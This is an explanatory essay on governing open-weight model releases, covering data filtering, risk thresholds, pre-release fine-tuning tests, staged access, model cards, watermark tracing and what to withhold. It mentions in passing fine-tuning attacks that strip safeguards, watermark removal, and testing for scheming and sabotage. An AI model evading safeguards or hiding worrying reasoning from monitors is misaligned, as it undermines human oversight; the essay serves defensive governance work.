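A developer can help outsiders check a release at every stage, from choosing the training data to tracing modified copies years later. It can publish most of its methods and results. It should keep back the few things that would help an attacker more than a checker, such as hazardous test questions, and show those only to people it has vetted.

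Suppose a developer is planning a general-purpose open-weight model and expects it to be about as good at biology as the best open models so far. The developer and its test scores are invented, but the methods it could use are real.

### Before training

Model size is one choice that nobody can undo after release. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate, before training starts, how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. The safety gap (how much more dangerous a model is without safeguards) grows with size, so a developer choosing between 50 billion and 400 billion weights should plan for what the larger model could do with its safeguards removed.

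The developer decides to filter detailed work on dangerous viruses out of the training data, since this has held up better than safeguards added later. A filter that searches for English terms will miss papers in Russian or Chinese, and Casper and colleagues list filtering across languages as an unsolved problem. They also warn that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it could mean starting again. Testing the filter on a small model first would catch some mistakes with little compute.

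The developer should then record the filter's rules and how much text it removed, and publish a cryptographic hash of the remaining data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If inspectors later receive the data and compute the same hash, they know the developer hasn't swapped in a cleaner version. The hash doesn't show whether the filter worked or whether the developer trained on anything else, so inspectors also need the more demanding checks on training records.

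### How dangerous is too dangerous?

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for developers in this position, adapting an earlier one by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Many of the earlier framework's measures, such as checking customers' identities and filtering API traffic, stop working once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the developer asks | In the example |
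|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where will people run the model, and who will oversee them? | Anywhere, often with no oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm? | Terrorists, a careless laboratory or a fault in the model |
| Enabling capability | What could a well-resourced team get the model to do? | Its biology skills after fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well could society resist the harm or recover from it? | Whether companies that make DNA screen their orders |

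A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. Environment, threats and capability together determine the risk, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement instead of setting a pass mark for each dimension.

A model that is too dangerous one year could therefore be acceptable the next if DNA companies start screening every order in the meantime. Open models can also improve resilience. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how Hugging Face used one to investigate its own breach.

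Resilience is hard to apply to an open-weight model, though. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but every society receives an open-weight model at once, so a developer in a country with good DNA screening would also have to consider countries with none.

The framework divides possible users into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the model's developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download, so the model's developer can't assume that ordinary users will have only the safe version.

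Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models, partly because closed developers can stop some misuse with filters and account bans. A model that scores 50% on a test of dangerous biology might therefore be acceptable behind a well-monitored API but not as a download.

Tse and colleagues lower the threshold partly because others can modify the model, but they also ask developers to measure what the model can do after modification, so a developer could count the same danger twice. A developer that has already tested a fine-tuned copy should lower the threshold only for what that test leaves out, mainly the lack of monitoring and the chance that someone will find a better way to fine-tune.

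The judgement puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from likely modified copies. The developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation and watches for problems.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer restricts access or widens it in steps.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a defined red line, for example in biology or hacking. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

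If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others to limit the damage.

### Weaknesses of the framework

The framework gives developers few numbers. It takes its red lines from the earlier framework, and Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower the thresholds for open-weight models should be. So two careful developers could get the same scores for a model and still put it in different zones.

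Such numbers are hard to justify for disasters that have never happened. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out that estimates of rare catastrophes can cover too wide a range to support a clear threshold. They recommend a margin of safety and thresholds that are "good, not perfect", but don't set the red lines either.

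The other problem is that Z.ai helped write rules for its own releases. Three of the framework's eight contributors work there. Their experience probably made the advice more practical, but Z.ai also has an interest in lenient rules.

In their framework, Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as a working example of restricted access followed by publication, and write that Z.ai published the weights only once its safety evaluations were complete. But the source they cite is Z.ai's own statement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out, so it could describe the company's plan but not confirm that Z.ai had carried it out. They also don't say which zone the model was in, which would have been the most useful thing for another developer to know.

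### Testing before release

The developer in the example can supply the missing numbers itself. It might decide to publish the weights if the best fine-tuned copy scores below 40% on an agreed biology test, offer only hosted access between 40% and 55%, and keep the model private above that. It has to choose these limits before it sees any results, or it could set a limit just above its own score.

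If the developer doesn't want competitors to read the rule yet, it can publish a hash of the document and release the text later. Anyone can then confirm that the rule hasn't changed. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of several rules and reveal whichever one suited it, so it should also give the text to an outside evaluator at the start. Nobody can force the developer to follow its rule, but outsiders could see if it didn't.

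The rule should allow for measurement error. Suppose the best copy gets 39% of 200 questions right. The 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

The model's true score could therefore be as high as 46%, which is in the range for hosted access only. A cautious developer would use the higher figure. Reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 1,000 questions, and even a test that size wouldn't account for a better attack that nobody had tried.

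The developer must also decide which attacker it is worried about. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register trial plans before trials begin. The description covers the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, the attacker might be three people with biology degrees who have $100,000, a rented laboratory and a year.

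Evaluators can then choose a realistic fine-tuning budget, and readers can see what the result covers. A model that withstands this small team might still fail against a state laboratory. A developer could also pick a weak attacker to get an easy pass, so evaluators should help decide how the attacker is described.

The evaluators need the weights, the training records and a copy of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. They could make the copy themselves, but that would take time they need for testing. The copy is probably the most dangerous file the developer has, because a thief would get the model without its safeguards before the developer had decided to release the model. The developer should keep the copy on a secured system and let the evaluators work there.

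Thinking Machines divided the outside testing of its Inkling models among four organisations. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users such as people at risk of suicide, FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company's own tests included harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. These pairs can show whether a model refuses too much or too little.

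Thinking Machines tested the fine-tuned copies itself, so the company with the most to gain from the open release also answered the most important question about it. Its post on the tests also gives conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close Inkling came to causing concern.

Late changes can make good test results obsolete, so Tse and colleagues ask developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the later stages of training, the model's design, its tools or the form of release. If the developer in the example adds web search a week before launch, it should rerun the biology tests, because the model may now be able to look up what the filter removed.

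### Choosing how to release the model

Staged release means widening access in steps and using each step to learn something before taking the next. Thinking Machines describes several steps that a developer could use:

- Trusted defenders get early access through an API, so that they can look for weaknesses and repair their systems.
- The public gets monitored access, which can reveal unexpected misuse.
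- Customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still withdraw access.
- Vetted safety researchers get white-box access and study how the model fails.
- Everyone gets the weights.

The company doesn't treat the last step as inevitable. It also wants the steps to follow each other quickly, because defences built against an old model soon lose their value.

Hosted fine-tuning is the closest a developer can get to testing an open release in advance. Casper and colleagues note that developers using it this way typically won't want to restrict the training data, since they want to see what people would do with the weights. But a month without observed misuse is weak evidence of safety, because anyone planning an attack knows the developer is watching and may wait until the weights can be downloaded. Defenders' findings during that month are more useful because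 they don't depend on attackers revealing themselves.

Inkling's release barely tested this approach. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company offered the weights and hosted fine-tuning at launch, but held back the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. That was reasonable for a model behind the frontier, but it doesn't show how the steps would work for a more dangerous model.

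Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also want access to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only verified researchers download it, with controls like those on medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a restricted environment that doesn't give them the weights.

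Verified downloads let researchers do almost anything they could do with open weights, but one leak would end the developer's control over who has the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA. Sandboxes are safer for large groups, though researchers can run only the experiments the sandbox allows. The developer in the example could give the weights to five biosecurity laboratories and offer a sandbox to 500 universities.

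The three proposals differ most over who decides whether to release a model. Thinking Machines leaves the decision to the developer, informed by outside tests. Tse and colleagues do too, but call for a third-party audit of any open model that is more capable than the best closed models. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and test methods, and developers to follow those standards before releasing anything. They also accept that some future models may never be safe enough to release openly, which Thinking Machines is more reluctant to say.

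Özcan and colleagues have the best answer to the conflict of interest, since a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own model, but their answer is also the furthest from being put into practice. They acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities, with Britain's focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's on applications.

### What to publish with the weights

The developer should publish a model card, its evaluation code, a hash of the weights and some training checkpoints. Each helps with a different check.

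| Item | What outsiders can check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Which tests the developer reports, and on which version | The developer may leave out bad results |
| Evaluation code | Whether they get the same scores | The test may be a poor measure of real harm |
| Hash of the weights | Whether they have the original file | A hash shows nothing about whether the file is safe |
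| Checkpoints | How a behaviour developed during training | The developer may publish only the reassuring ones |

Developers should take some care with checkpoints saved before they added safeguards, because releasing these could spare an attacker some work. This matters little if the safeguards are only refusals, which are easy to remove anyway, and more if the developer has made a serious attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Vetted researchers could study those checkpoints without a public release.

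Tse and colleagues propose adding a section to model cards for models that reason at length before answering. The section would disclose whether the developer monitors all of that reasoning for safety or only the final answer, and what risks remain. This matters because a model can reason in a way that would worry a reader and still produce an acceptable answer.

In practice, documentation can be very thin. Willison (2026) found that the model card for Thinking Machines' Inkling was much shorter than he expected from an American developer, and that the training-data document was almost empty. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to the model but published little about how it was made.

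A model card also does little to govern how a model is used after release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, which analysed 500 cards on Hugging Face, argues for combining the card with an acceptable use policy and a licence. A company adapting the model would then find the model's dangers, the uses the developer forbids and the company's own legal duties in one place.

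The policy may be hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that these licences rest on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. People who receive a model may also have no duty to enforce the rules against those they pass it to. Private companies will probably still comply to avoid legal risk.

### Tracing modified copies

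Suppose that six months after a developer releases a model's weights, an outside researcher finds that a certain kind of prompt makes the model give dangerously wrong medical advice. The developer can correct its own copy in a day, but it then has to find and warn everyone who has built on the old version.

Public documentation of the limits on a model's use is soon lost as people modify the model. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and Zhou (2026) audited 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face to see whether these limits were still documented after successive modifications. The evidence halved with every 1.31 modifications. At that rate, about 59% remains after one modification and 20% after three. Beyond seven modifications, at least 80% of the descendants had too little public information for anyone to determine what rules applied.

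These figures show missing paperwork, not proven violations. But a developer that can't track its licence through three successive modifications of its model will probably also struggle to pass on a safety warning through them.

Before release, the developer could build a watermark into the weights, such as an unusual response to a secret phrase, and later check other models for it. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, compression or merging. A watermark could therefore help the developer find a hospital that isn't trying to hide its model's origin, but a criminal could remove it.

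Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to infer whether one descends from the other. This needs no preparation by the developer, and it works reasonably well for simple fine-tuned copies but not yet for models merged from several parents. Checking a whole platform also takes an enormous number of comparisons. If a tool wrongly matched 1% of unrelated models, a search through 2.1 million repositories would produce about 21,000 false matches, so the developer would have to check any match before accusing someone of breaking its licence.

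Hosting platforms could help by asking people who upload a modified model to name its parent, copying the parent's warnings to the new page, and notifying the owners of derivatives when the developer reports a flaw. This would reach honest users quickly, but it would miss private copies and anyone who lied about the parent.

### Reporting incidents

The developer also needs a way to hear about problems. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how to report a security flaw and when the company will treat outside research as authorised and in good faith. A policy like this reassures researchers, especially if it also covers tests of the model's safeguards.

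Open-weight developers will mostly have to rely on others for information about misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of comparable hosted models, since people may try the same things with downloaded ones. For example, a hosting company that notices customers using a new trick to get laboratory instructions could tell the developer, which could test the trick and warn the other hosts. Özcan and colleagues want national agencies to collect such reports in a common form, so that related incidents at different companies aren't mistaken for isolated cases.

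Companies may withhold reports because they fear lawsuits or embarrassment, and misuse of private copies may never be discovered. A year with no reports therefore wouldn't confirm the developer's safety claims.

Later fine-tuning by outsiders is a better check on the decision to release. If the developer estimated a worst-case score of 39% and a university gets 60% within the same budget, the developer's test was too weak. The developer can't reverse the release, but it should publish the comparison and leave a larger margin next time.

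### Sixteen research problems

Many of these methods fail because the research isn't finished. Casper and colleagues identify 16 open problems across a model's lifecycle, from its training data to the models derived from it.

| Stage | Open problems | What developers could add |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangers filtering prevents; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; how abilities arise from the data | Comparisons between large models, with details of what they removed |
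| Training methods | Unlearning that survives tampering; changing a model's beliefs without side effects; stopping it from using hazardous material it looks up | Trials during the main training run |
| Testing | Standard tests of tampering; which modifications to try; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models | Full results from their own attacks |
| Staged release | Theft of the hidden part of a split model; making split models cheaper to run; whether locked or encrypted models are practical | Trials with real users |
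| Tracing | Durable watermarks; working out ancestry at scale; affordable proof of how a model was trained | Watermarks before release, and training records |

Outsiders can make good progress on testing methods and on tracing models' ancestry without a developer's permission, because public weights provide most of what they need. Work on large-scale training needs developers, because few others can afford it. Only the developer can watermark the original file, and only it has the records needed to prove how it trained the model.

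Research on staged release needs developers too. In a split release, users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer runs the rest. The developer keeps some control, but the model runs more slowly because the two parts have to communicate for every piece of text it produces. Nobody knows how large the hidden part must be to stop an attacker from reconstructing it. Encryption that lets a model run without being decrypted is further off for large models. It is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and Inkling, according to Willison, has 975 billion.

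Casper and colleagues also examined the documentation for the ten organisations' most downloaded models released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned staged release, tracing or training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but then other researchers can't build on it.

A developer with a modest budget could still help by training two small models that are identical except for the biology filter, publishing both if they are too weak to be dangerous, and reporting how much the filter reduced performance. Other researchers could then attack the pair in ways the developer hadn't considered.

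### What to publish and what to withhold

Casper and colleagues argue that a science of open-weight safety needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Özcan and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that publishing the training data and code along with the weights makes it easier for others to retrain a model for harmful purposes.

They disagree less than they seem to, because a developer can explain a method without sharing every file it used. The best test for sharing an item is whether it would help a checker more than an attacker.

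| Subject | Publish | Share with vetted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The general method, amounts removed and effects | The list of removed documents |
| Dangerous-ability tests | What they measure, the scores and harmless sample questions | Hazardous questions and answers |
| Fine-tuning attacks | The type of attack, its cost and the rise in score | Training data, exact settings and the modified copy |
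| Failed safeguards | What the developer tried and how quickly it failed | Details that would defeat a safeguard already in use |
| Defensive tools | The tools, with their code and weights | Usually nothing |

Developers should keep back the list of documents the filter removed. A developer might want to publish it to prove that the filter was thorough, but the list would also help someone who wants to make a weapon find the most hazardous papers in biology. An evaluator can instead inspect a random sample of the list and report how many documents the filter removed by mistake.

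Developers should share negative results much more readily. If one company spends $2 million on a safeguard that fails after 50 steps of fine-tuning, sharing that result can spare others the same expense. Companies have little reason to advertise failures, and journals may prefer defences that work. A short report giving the method, budget and result would often be enough.

Defensive tools are the easiest to justify releasing. Tse and colleagues cite as good practice Alibaba's release of its Qwen3Guard safety classifier with weights, a technical report and benchmarks. Attackers can study such a classifier to find ways past it, but keeping it secret would protect very little because they can also run the model without it.

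Secrecy also keeps test questions out of the next model's training data, but secret tests are hard to trust. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged possible weapons risks in its closed model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without disclosing the specific tests or thresholds. DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks at about that time, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it would also have crossed Anthropic's undisclosed threshold.

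A secret test may also contain mistakes that only its authors could notice. The developer in the example can reduce this problem by giving the questions to two evaluators who don't work for each other and letting both publish their scores and criticisms. It can also publish a hash of the test, so the evaluators can later confirm that it used the same questions for the next model. A government safety institute could pass on sensitive findings the way Özcan and colleagues suggest for classified information, by telling regulators and other developers what they need to know without revealing how to repeat the attack.

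Everyone else would still have to trust those few evaluators. The developer should therefore withhold as little as it can and regularly review what it withholds. For example, once an attack method has appeared in a public paper, keeping the developer's own version secret no longer protects anyone, and publishing it would let many more people check the result.
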